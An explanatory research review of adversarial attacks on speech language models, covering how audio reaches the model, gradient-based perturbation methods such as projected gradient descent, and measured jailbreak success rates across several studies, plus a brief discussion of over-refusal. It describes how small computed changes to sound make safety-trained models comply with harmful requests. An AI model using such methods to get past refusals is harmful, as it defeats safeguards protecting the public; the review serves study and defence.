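# Adversarial attacks on continuous speech input to large language models, and their effect on harmless, helpful and honest behaviour

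## How does a language model take in speech, and what do harmless, helpful and honest mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes an answer by predicting one token after another. A speech language model is a large language model that accepts speech directly, without first transcribing it. Developers usually build one from a finished text model, called the backbone, by adding a component that converts sound into something the backbone can process. OpenAI brought the idea to a wide public in 2024 with GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* lists risks that OpenAI examined because of the model's audio abilities, including identifying speakers, generating voices without authorisation and answering requests that the company disallows.

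In an adversarial attack on such a model, the attacker computes a small change to the sound, often one that a listener would barely notice, which makes the model behave as the attacker wants, for instance by answering a request it would otherwise refuse. Speech might be a weak point for two reasons. First, sound can reach the backbone as real-valued numbers, which an attacker can shift by tiny steps, whereas text changes only by whole tokens. Second, developers have taught models to refuse harmful requests largely with written examples, so refusals might be weaker for speech regardless of the form in which it reaches the backbone. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what the backbone receives.

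### From sound to the backbone

Suppose a user plays an anonymous voice message to an assistant and then asks aloud, "Whose voice is that?" The whole recording lasts eight seconds. At 16,000 samples per second, it is a list of 128,000 numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant.

In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the words and a separate, ordinary text model answers the transcript. For this recording the text model would get perhaps twenty-five words and nothing about the voice, so it could not name the caller unless the message did. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks, but note that it loses the speaker's identity, emotion and tone (often the only sign of sarcasm), carries the recogniser's mistakes into the answer, and adds delay by running several systems in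 turn. The transcript also limits an attacker, because a change in the sound affects the text model only if it changes the written words.

A model with continuous speech input has no such transcript between the sound and the backbone. A speech encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors h₁, h₂, …, each a list of numbers that can take any real value. A spoken sentence produces many more vectors than its text has tokens, so a downsampling step shortens the sequence. An adapter then converts each vector to the width the backbone uses, and the backbone processes the results together with the vectors for any written text. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a plain version of this design, in which downsampling joins each pair of neighbouring vectors into one and the adapter is a single linear layer. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*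 (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes a much larger system, which measures the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds and then shortens the sequence sixteenfold, so that each vector covers about 160 milliseconds. The eight-second recording becomes 800 measurements and then 50 vectors, which can still carry traces of the caller's voice.

With discrete speech tokens there is an extra rounding step. A codebook holds a finite number of reference vectors c₁, …, c_K, and the tokenizer replaces each encoder vector h with the number of the nearest entry:

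z = argmin over k of ‖h − c_k‖

Developers add these numbers to the backbone's vocabulary, and the backbone looks up z in a table as it does a word. Wang and colleagues found their 2,000 reference vectors by K-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors. They then merged runs of identical tokens and combined frequent sequences into longer units, giving a final vocabulary of 6,000. This typically cuts the sequence to 30% to 60% of its original length. Working systems differ a good deal in how finely they divide the sound. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a codebook of 4,096 entries and 40 tokens per second, or 320 tokens for the eight-second recording. *GLM-4-Voice* (2024) places the rounding step inside the encoder of a speech recogniser and produces 12.5 tokens per second, or 100 for the recording. *UniAudio-Token* (2026) gives the size of GLM-4-Voice's codebook as 16,384.

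Whether these tokens preserve the caller's voice depends on the codebook. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic tokens, which represent the sounds of the language and lose much of what is specific to a speaker, from audio codec tokens, which come from compression systems and keep more acoustic detail.

The backbone computes with vectors in both designs, but discrete tokens limit its input to the vectors in a finite table. Each frame of sound is matched to the nearest entry in that table. If a small change to the sound leaves every frame nearest to the same entry, the change never reaches the backbone. If it moves a frame nearer to a different entry, the backbone receives a different token. Continuous input also passes on changes smaller than a switch between tokens.

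Wang and colleagues put figures on the gap. They define the bit rate of a token stream as

R = C × R_s × log₂ V

where C is the number of codebooks, R_s the number of codes per second and V the size of the vocabulary. Thirteen bits are enough to number 6,000 entries, and at 50 tokens per second this gives 13 × 50 = 650 bits per second. (A caption in the same paper has 25 tokens per second, which would halve the figure.) The continuous features consist of 1,024 numbers of 32 bits each, 25 times per second: 32 × 1,024 × 25 = 819,200 bits per second, about 1,260 times as much. Clustering therefore removes 99.9% of the bits.

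32-bit vectors contain a lot of numerical redundancy, so, as Wang and colleagues warn, the figure does not mean that clustering removes 99.9% of the information. At 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, the original recording takes up 256,000 bits per second. The features computed from it take up more than three times as much, but they cannot contain more information about the sound than the recording does. The bit rate is a better guide to how many different inputs the backbone could receive than to how much information it gets from any one of them.

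Some systems use both kinds of input. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that takes continuous vectors and discrete tokens together, each at 25 per second. Training of LongCat-Flash-Omni began with discrete tokens and later switched to continuous input features because, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the tokens made it harder for the model to capture fine acoustic detail. Papers also use the word "token" for continuous input, so the reader has to check whether the input goes through a codebook. The survey *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (2024) uses the term "continuous tokens", and the Qwen Team calls its encoder's output "audio tokens" although no codebook is involved.

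A speech language model that receives no transcript may still form one internally. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) decoded the intermediate layers of speech language models and found the literal transcript emerging. Erasing text representations from those layers showed that the models needed them. Billa concludes that current speech models amount to expensive cascades in most deployed uses. If this holds widely, refusals learned from text should carry over to speech at least in part, since the backbone reconstructs much the same words.

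### Harmless, helpful and honest

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic proposed the usual standard for an assistant's behaviour. They count an AI system as aligned with human values if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and they acknowledge that these terms are subtle and partly subjective.

A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question concisely and efficiently, as long as this is not harmful. It asks for missing details and, ideally, suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. It is also honest about its own abilities and knowledge. Askell and colleagues do not think it is enough for a model to imitate a humble expert's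 answers. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, ideally recognises disguised requests for such aid, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. What counts as harm varies with people, cultures and circumstances.

The question about the voice message shows how these aims can conflict. Naming the caller would help the user, but the caller may have good reason to stay anonymous, and a name could expose them to harassment. An assistant that can tell voices apart could protect the caller by claiming that it can't, but that claim would be false. If the assistant really can't tell voices apart, a confident guess would be dishonest and might harm somebody who never left a message. An honest refusal would say that the assistant does not identify people by voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify a person from a voice, though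 the model still names the people associated with famous quotations, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*.

Askell and colleagues would class the clash between user and caller as an inter-agent conflict, in which the assistant cannot help one person without harming another. They consider such conflicts harder to resolve than conflicts within one person's interests, such as when an honest answer hurts the listener's feelings. They also argue that honesty reduces to helpfulness and harmlessness, since people value it either for itself or for its uses, but they list it separately because it is important and distinct enough to deserve its own attention. Tests of attacks should also cover honesty separately, because a perturbation can make a model misreport what somebody said without producing any forbidden content,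 and a test for forbidden content alone would miss it.

### Refusals and attacks on them

After general training on large amounts of text, developers train text models further to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a widely used method. People choose between alternative answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards answers that the preference model scores highly. The paper did not explicitly target honesty, on the view that other techniques might suit it better, although the models did improve on honesty tests. "Safety-trained" therefore refers mostly to harmlessness.

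A jailbreak is an input, sometimes just clever wording, that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to a sound x, computed so that the model responds to x + δ the way the attacker wants. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety" for a model's ability to handle harmful spoken requests properly however they sound, and "security" for its resilience to deliberate tampering with the input. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* system card describes testing the safety of its newer voice models with real recordings from users who agreed to share them. These recordings are good evidence of how the models handle ordinary speech, but they give little idea of what a computed perturbation would do.

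How an attacker finds the perturbation δ depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each sample of the recording would make the desired response more likely. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients and typically sees only the model's responses. One option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes δ on an accessible model and hopes that it also works on the target.

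### What the measurements count

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it depends on how researchers define an attempt and a success. For *SpeechGuard*, an early Amazon study of such attacks, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) started with 390 harmful written questions and kept the 180 that two leading text models both declined to answer. Fifteen people read them aloud, and the team collected the speech at two sampling rates, which made 360 recordings. An attack succeeded only if the response was both unsafe and relevant to the question. The relevance condition matters because speech models mishear questions. One model, asked about laundering money, gave a harmless explanation of lending money. SpeechGPT, a public model that uses discrete tokens, responded safely to 61.3% of the recordings, but safely and relevantly to only 43.9%. The team computed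 attack success only over recordings that the model had handled safely before the attack, so a 90% rate in their work does not mean that attacks succeeded on 90% of all harmful requests.

A model that refused every request would score as perfectly harmless on these recordings but would be useless. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and detecting it requires a set of harmless questions, of which Peri and colleagues used 100. A low score on these questions can reflect either over-refusal or limited ability. Their speech model on the small backbone Flan-T5-XL was safe on 97.5% of the harmful recordings but helpful on only 42% of the harmless questions. Limited ability is the more likely cause, because the original backbone, without any safety training, was helpful on only 27% of the written versions.

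Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so most studies use another language model as the judge. Peri and colleagues labelled 100 question-and-answer pairs themselves, tried several instructions for the model Claude 2.1, and kept the instructions that produced labels closest to their own. Choosing the best performer on a small sample tends to overstate the judge's accuracy somewhat, and the team acknowledges that the judge's labels may not always match human ones. Aloufi and colleagues used a different judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. Small differences in attack success rates between two papers may therefore come from the judges.

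The remaining measure is loudness. Peri and colleagues report the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which compares the energy of the original samples xᵢ with the energy of the changes δᵢ:

SPR = 10 × log₁₀ ( Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ² )

The ratio is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a quieter perturbation. Each 10 dB is a factor of ten in energy. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, the height of the sound wave, so a factor of ten in amplitude is 20 dB. At 60 dB, the perturbation has a millionth of the energy of the speech and a thousandth of its amplitude. In a 16-bit recording, whose samples run from −32,768 to 32,767, it would change speech with a typical amplitude of 3,000 by about 3. The ratio is an average over the whole recording, so it does not fully reflect how audible a perturbation is. The same energy is easier to hear when it is packed into a short pause than when it is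 spread underneath the words.

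## Why might a continuous input be easier to attack than text?

Researchers give three reasons for expecting sound to be easier to attack than text. First, a gradient shows an attacker how to change every sample of a recording, but it doesn't show which word to swap for which. Second, a recording has so many samples that changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. Third, the vectors that the backbone receives from sound can be unlike those of any word, so safety training on written text may not have covered them. The gradient argument has the best support, though mainly as an explanation of why attacks on text models, which also succeed, take more computation.

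### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the model's weights first picks a response y, usually the opening of an answer that goes along with the request. The attacker wants to reduce the loss L = −log p(y | x), which is large when the model is unlikely to give that response to the recording x. With continuous speech input, the calculations between the waveform and the output probabilities normally have usable slopes, so one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to every sample. The eight-second recording has 128,000 of these slopes.

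Projected gradient descent turns the slopes into a perturbation by repeating one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵗ − α · sgn( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) ]

Here x⁰ is the original recording, xᵗ is the version after t updates, and θ is the model's weights, which the attacker does not change. ∇ₓL is the gradient, the list of slopes. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, so every sample moves by the same small amount α in whichever direction lowers the loss. If a sample then differs from its original value by more than a limit ε, the projection Π brings it back within that limit.

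Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how reliable the method is on image classifiers. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the runs for each image ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone would not find much stronger changes. Their networks were far smaller than language models, so the result is only weak evidence about them.

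An attacker can't adjust text in very small steps, because text changes only by whole tokens. The attacker can compute a gradient for the vector that represents a token, but a step along that gradient generally ends at a vector that doesn't represent any token. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore use the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements. They run the model on a random selection from the shortlist, keep the replacement that lowers the loss most, and repeat the process. The trial runs are necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change.

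An attacker cannot try every possible input. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 possible forms. But a large number of possibilities does not by itself make an attack hard. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) considers an image that takes up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts images and text. There are about 10^362,507 such images, compared with 10^128 texts of 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000. The images are still easier to work with, because an attacker can follow the gradient from one image to a slightly better one.

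In early experiments, continuous input looked much easier to attack than text. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked four versions of models that accept images, and every attempt produced the intended toxic output. Published search methods for text mostly failed on Vicuna, an open text model with safety training. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, the team built a test with known answers. They used brute force to find short strings that made the older model GPT-2 produce a particular rare token, then tested whether the search methods could find any string with the same effect. The better method solved 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Carlini and colleagues concluded that failed attacks did not prove a text model was robust, and conjectured that better search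 would break such models too.

A month later, results from Zou and colleagues supported them. Their search made Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful instructions and, in a separate test, reproduce 88 of 100 harmful strings exactly. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, reproduced 25. The main difference is that AutoPrompt tries replacements only at one position chosen in advance, while the newer method considers every position at each step. If such a small change can more than triple the success rate, any measured gap between text and continuous input depends heavily on the text search methods available at the time.

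### Many small changes

Suppose a model computed a single score from two seconds of sound by multiplying each of the 32,000 samples by a weight and adding up the results. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker change each sample by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the attacker raises the samples with positive weights and lowers the others, every sample adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, and the score rises by

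32,000 × 0.00001 = 0.32

If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

√32,000 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0018

The aligned change is 179 times as effective as random noise of the same energy. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, both changes have a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 40 dB. Random noise would need an amplitude of about 0.18 to shift the score by 0.32, making it louder than the speech.

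*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's score. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, changing each input by ε, aligned with the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε × m × n. More inputs therefore mean a larger shift. A simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after an aligned change to every pixel. Each pixel moved by a quarter of its range, which is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. A deeper network trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of the digits with aligned changes, about as many as a network without such training.

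However, according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a linear classifier with many inputs is easy to attack only if its score is also close to the decision threshold relative to the overall size of the weights. In the example, a shift of 0.32 changes the classification if the score lies 0.2 from the threshold, but not if it lies 5 away. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable to such attacks.

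Speech networks are also far from linear. Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, when they attacked the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. They tried to make it produce ten chosen wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and succeeded every time. The peak of their changes was on average 31 dB below the peak of the speech. But the attack needed many updates, because a single step along the gradient, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used to fool image classifiers, lowered the loss at first and then stopped helping. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the conversion of the waveform into frequency bands and to the recogniser's many recurrent steps.

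Evidence from image networks also counts against the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that these networks were more non-linear in the direction of a gradient-based attack than in random directions. The example above therefore gives good reason not to trust quietness as a protection, but it does not fully explain why attacks on deep networks work. Projected gradient descent does not need linearity, because it recalculates the gradient at every update.

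### Vectors that match no word

A text model trains only on the vectors in its token table. Sound can produce vectors between and beyond those, and refusal behaviour learned from text might not carry over to them.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compared two attacks on a language model with 70 million parameters. One freely changed the vectors at the start of the input, and the other replaced the tokens there. Changing a single vector was enough to dictate about 24 output tokens exactly, while dictating one output token by replacement took about 8 input tokens. Each vector therefore gave roughly 200 times as much control over the output as each token.

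Most of that advantage seems to come from how many more values a vector can take than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 50,304 carries about 16 bits, while one of this model's vectors, with 512 numbers of 16 bits each, carries 8,192. Tokens were more effective per bit, since the attacker needed about 8 bits of token choice to fix one bit of output, against 22 bits of vector. We would expect the opposite if vectors that match no token were especially easy to exploit. Fort attributes the result to the model having learned to respond to tokens and never having received arbitrary vectors. He still calls tokenization a very powerful defence in some sense, because it gives the attacker so few options. However, the experiment used random target strings and did not test refusals. It also let the attacker set vectors directly, whereas an attacker who works through sound can use only the vectors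 that the encoder produces.

*Con Instruction* (Geng, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals through an encoder by adjusting random noise until its vectors lay close to those of a written harmful request. The speech language model Qwen-Audio complied with 61% of the requests in this form and with 1% of the same requests as text. Its responses to the audio were relevant to the request 85% of the time, so it evidently picked up the meaning. The lower refusal rate fits the idea that refusals are tied closely to the exact vectors of words, but it fits equally well with refusals being weaker for audio in general.

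Some effective perturbations may still contain language. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, altered recordings to make the speech language model SALMONN produce toxic text, then examined how the model's speech-recognition component transcribed them. The transcripts contained first-person toxic speech that human listeners could not make out in the recordings. In such cases the attack has in effect added words to the recording, and the backbone may be receiving something quite close to text.

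There is also evidence that protection learned from text can extend beyond word vectors. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a Meta model that accepts images, after adding a defence called Circuit Breakers, which alters how the model internally processes harmful content. The defence had been trained only on text attacks, but it cut the success rate of the image attacks from about 70% to between 0% and 4%. The attacks were not designed to get around the defence, but the result shows that a defence can protect against attacks through continuous input without being trained on them.

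### What reduces the attacker's advantage

Speech encoders discard much of the signal, and changes to the discarded parts don't affect the output. This leaves the attacker fewer useful changes, but an attacker who follows the gradient already avoids the useless ones, because the gradient is zero for any sample that has no effect on the output. If only a tenth of the 32,000 samples in the linear example affected the score, the aligned shift would fall to 0.032, which is still 57 times the typical random shift of about 0.0006.

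Some components block gradients altogether, which makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Rounding to a codebook does this because the slope is zero wherever the chosen entry stays the same. MP3 compression also involves rounding. Carlini and Wagner got past it by computing gradients as if the compression did nothing, but the resulting changes were about 15 dB louder.

In a black-box attack, the attacker must either work without gradients or estimate them by sending the model many slightly different recordings. Peri and colleagues point out that estimating gradients takes a lot of computation and that companies can limit the number of queries. The attack in *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) used neither gradients nor the speech classifier's parameters and design, and it still produced the chosen label in 87% of attempts. But getting a classifier to output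 a chosen label is a much smaller task than getting a language model to give a whole chosen answer. The argument from gradients therefore applies to closed products only indirectly, through transfer attacks.

Attacks that work on recordings may also fail when the sound is played in a room. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working when they played the sound through a loudspeaker and recorded it again, though an attacker who can upload a sound file avoids this problem. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made progress on it in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, with perturbations that survived realistic simulations of a room. They also hid perturbations beneath louder parts of the speech, where listeners would not hear them, and the speech recogniser still output every full sentence they aimed for.

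### Comparing continuous input and text fairly

A fair test of whether continuous input is easier to attack than text would attack one model through both channels, with the same requests, target responses, judge and amount of computation. It would use the best available search for text and report how often the model complies through each channel before any attack. It is harder to give the attacker equal freedom to change the input in both channels. For the same number of input positions, continuous vectors carry far more bits than tokens, as Fort's figures show. There is also no obvious way to make a change in one channel as noticeable as a change in the other, since even a short string of gibberish stands out on a screen.

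Qi and colleagues came close to such a test with images. They attacked MiniGPT-4, whose backbone is Vicuna, through an image or through text that took up the same 32 positions. Both attacks minimised the same loss on the same 66 hateful sentences, for the same number of updates. The team then gave the model 40 harmful written instructions together with the image or text, and checked by hand how often it complied:

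| Attack | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary image) | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Image, small changes only | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Image, any change | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Text, any tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The text attack used about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, but it was weaker than the unrestricted image in every category. For violence and crime, it made the model comply less often than with no attack. Compared with the image limited to small changes, the text attack did better on disinformation and worse in the other three categories. But the text attack used AutoPrompt's search method, which Zou and colleagues soon outperformed by a wide margin. Qi and colleagues had warned that a better search method might narrow the gap.

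Rando and colleagues repeated the comparison on Chameleon with the stronger search of Zou and colleagues. Chameleon normally rounds images to discrete tokens, so they bypassed that step with a small network that passes on continuous values. The image attack then succeeded on 57 of 80 harmful requests (71%) and the text attack on 51 (64%), a difference that could easily be chance. The text search needed two to three times as much computation, but the image attack did only slightly better even though it used 1,024 positions and the text attack only 20. With the normal rounding restored, the same kind of image attack succeeded at most 47.5% of the time, less often than the text attack.

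Together, the two tests support a modest version of the claim. Attacks on continuous input took less effort in both, but they succeeded much more often than a weak text search and only slightly more often than a strong one. Ease of attack also depends on the model. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, all the models took continuous image input, yet one needed a change more than four times as large as another before it produced toxic output.

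Both comparisons used images. Peri and colleagues rely on earlier work, including that of Qi and colleagues, when they describe continuous signals as easier to attack. The reasoning about gradients also applies to sound, but the size of the advantage may differ, because speech encoders compress their input differently and a spoken sentence takes up a different number of positions. A test with speech would also need a control that the image tests did not need, because their harmful requests stayed in writing and only the image changed. When the request is spoken, the model must also be tested on the unaltered recording. Otherwise, if the model is already weak at refusing requests in ordinary speech, the test will count that weakness as a success of the perturbation.

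## How often do small changes to the sound make a safety-trained model comply?

In white-box tests, researchers have made speech language models comply with most of the harmful requests they tried. Across five studies from 2024 to 2026, the main attack succeeded on roughly 60% to 97% of requests, depending on the model, while random noise usually had little effect. The rates are hard to compare because the studies used different judges, set very different limits on how loud the changes could be, and tested models that complied at different rates without any attack.

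### SpeechGuard

For SpeechGuard, the first of these studies, Peri and colleagues built four speech language models and attacked them with the 360 recordings described earlier. Each model joined a speech encoder to one of two public text models, Flan-T5-XL or Mistral-7B. As released, Flan-T5-XL responded safely to only 2.2% of the written questions and Mistral-7B to 3.9%. The team trained the combined models to refuse, using about 150 hours of synthetic spoken instructions with written answers, some of them refusals. Afterwards, the two models built on Flan-T5-XL responded safely to about 98% of the spoken questions, and the one built on the released Mistral-7B to 81%. The fourth model used a version of Mistral-7B that the team had fine-tuned on written safety examples before the speech training, and it responded safely to 84%.

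Peri and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each recording. As a control, they added random noise at two levels, tried each level three times, and counted a success if any of the three responses was both unsafe and relevant.

| Backbone | Attack success rate | Average signal-to-perturbation ratio | Random noise, 30 dB | Random noise, 60 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 93.4% | 62 dB | 0.6% | 0.3% |
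| Flan-T5-XL, speech model first trained to transcribe | 95.2% | 64 dB | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B, speech model first trained to transcribe | 96.6% | 68 dB | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-7B with written safety training, speech model first trained to transcribe | 97.0% | 68 dB | 7.3% | 5.0% |

The last model had handled 302 recordings safely and relevantly before the attack, so a 97% success rate means the attack failed on about nine. The noise at 30 dB had roughly 1,600 to 6,300 times the energy of the computed perturbations but succeeded far less often. The comparison somewhat favours the attack, because the team checked responses during the attack and stopped at the first one judged unsafe and relevant. This gave the judge many more chances to mislabel a response than the three it had with noise. But judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap of about ninety percentage points.

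However, random noise alone drew unsafe and relevant responses from SpeechGPT, the public model with discrete speech tokens, for 20.3% of the recordings at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB. Some refusals are evidently so unstable that an attacker hardly needs gradients to overcome them.

Three of the four backbones had no safety training of their own, so those models learned refusals only from the speech training. Their failure shows that an attack can break refusals learned from speech, but not whether refusals learned from text carry over to speech. The fourth model is a closer test of this because its backbone had safety training on text. That training gave no visible protection, but it was fairly weak. A version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on text responded safely to only 63.9% of the written questions. Peri and colleagues also describe their work on safety-trained backbones as limited.

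The models in SpeechGuard had received safety training in speech and refused most harmful questions in ordinary speech, yet changes with about a millionth of the speech's energy made them comply. This suggests that a lack of such training is not the only reason speech models are vulnerable. SpeechGuard doesn't show whether speech is easier to attack than text, because neither its main experiments nor its appendices include an attack on the written questions.

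### Public models that refuse in text

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested two public models built on text models with safety training, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. Neither complied with any of 246 harmful requests in ordinary speech, and the text models complied with none in writing. Random noise also never succeeded, even when it could change each sample about twice as much as the attack could. The attack's computed perturbations succeeded on 79.5% of attempts against Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% against LLaMA-Omni.

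Three synthetic voices read every request. The attack's average success rate ranged from 76% to 82% across the voices on Qwen2-Audio, and from 89% to 93% on LLaMA-Omni. Success varied more with the subject of the request than with the voice. For one voice, the attack on Qwen2-Audio succeeded on every request about explosives but on only 60% of those about killing someone.

An earlier paper, *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024), left the spoken words unchanged and appended a short sound optimised to resemble a car horn or another city noise. The attacker follows the model's gradients in much the same way as in attacks that slightly alter the speech. With a language model as judge, success on 520 spoken requests rose from 1.5% to 88.4% on Qwen2-Audio and from 5.3% to 60.3% on SpeechGPT.

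As scored by the same judge, LLaMA-Omni complied with 52.3% of the requests before the sound was altered and 75.1% after the attack. This is hard to reconcile with the 0% in SPIRIT. Two more recent studies also found high rates of compliance with unaltered speech. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, audited AdvWave-P, a variant of the attack that spreads its changes across the speech itself. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, introduced their own attack and reran older ones. The table gives the main attack in each study.

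| Model | Study | Judge | Unaltered speech | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Djanibekov and colleagues | Phrase matching | 0% | 91.7% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Kang and colleagues | Language model | 52.3% | 75.1% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Chen and colleagues | Language model | 41% | 61% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Fang and colleagues | Language model | 49% | 71% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Djanibekov and colleagues | Phrase matching | 0% | 79.5% |
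| Qwen2-Audio | Kang and colleagues | Language model | 1.5% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Chen and colleagues | Language model | 0.8% | 76.7% |
| SpeechGPT | Kang and colleagues | Language model | 5.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Fang and colleagues | Language model | 1% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Fang and colleagues | Language model | 0% | 87% |

For Qwen2-Audio, the studies broadly agree that the model refuses nearly all requests in ordinary speech and complies with around four in five under attack. For LLaMA-Omni, three of the four studies found that the attack raised compliance by only 20 to 23 percentage points, because the model already complied with about half of the requests without it. A 92% success rate on that model is therefore poor evidence of a perturbation's effect. The different judges may explain part of the disagreement, and the studies also used different requests and voices.

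### What counts as compliance

Djanibekov and colleagues counted a response as a jailbreak if it contained an affirmative phrase such as "Sure" and none of a list of refusal phrases. An evasive answer with neither would count as a failed attack. Kang and colleagues also report results under a looser rule, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Under that rule, LLaMA-Omni complied with 92.8% of unaltered requests, compared with 52.3% according to the language-model judge. The model seems to produce many answers that neither refuse nor help.

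Phrase matching can also count harmless text as a success. In one example from *SPIRIT*, Qwen2-Audio was asked for a book promoting illegal drugs. It presented *The Great Gatsby* as such a book, summarised the plot, and added that readers should consider the negative consequences of drug use. Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge that they counted some answers as successes even though they began by complying and ended with a refusal. Peri and colleagues found that some of their jailbroken responses opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content.

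The attacks make this problem worse because they optimise only the opening of the response. When Fang and colleagues reran the SpeechGuard attack on Qwen3-Omni, none of the responses contained a refusal phrase, but a language-model judge found that only 42% complied. On LLaMA-Omni, the same attack had a compliance rate of 34%, below the 49% for unaltered speech, so forcing an agreeable opening apparently spoiled answers that the model would otherwise have given. When Fang and colleagues stopped the optimisation earlier in their own attack on Qwen3-Omni, 92% of the responses contained no refusal phrase, but only 32% complied. Continuing until the model was more likely to give the chosen opening raised compliance to 87%.

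Chen and colleagues are unusual in having measured their judge's mistakes. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for 520 requests to Qwen2-Audio, and it labelled 76.7% of the responses under attack as jailbreaks. One of the authors then labelled 120 such responses without knowing which condition they came from. The judge had flagged 2 of the 21 responses that the author considered safe, a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, and had missed 13 of the 99 that the author considered jailbreaks, a miss rate of 13.1%. If p is the true success rate, the judge should report

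0.767 = p × (1 − 0.131) + (1 − p) × 0.095

The first term covers the jailbreaks it catches and the second the safe responses it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives

p = (0.767 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095 − 0.131) ≈ 0.87

With so few labelled responses, the two error rates are themselves uncertain, and the team puts the corrected figure somewhere between 83% and 95%.

This correction assumes that one author's labels are correct. Using a stricter judge, GPT-5.6-sol, moved the estimate in the opposite direction. On a sample of 50 requests, GPT-5.6-sol classified 64% as jailbreaks, compared with 76% for GPT-4o-mini. The attack clearly works on Qwen2-Audio under either judge.

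### Loudness, effort and newer models

These studies differ in what they count as a small change. SpeechGuard's perturbations averaged 62 to 68 dB below the speech. For one version of their attack, Fang and colleagues report about 21 to 22 dB below the speech, a level they call moderate. Relative to the speech, that is more than 40 dB louder than most of SpeechGuard's perturbations, or over 10,000 times the energy. At 21 dB, the perturbation has about 9% of the speech's amplitude, so a listener could well notice it in a quiet recording.

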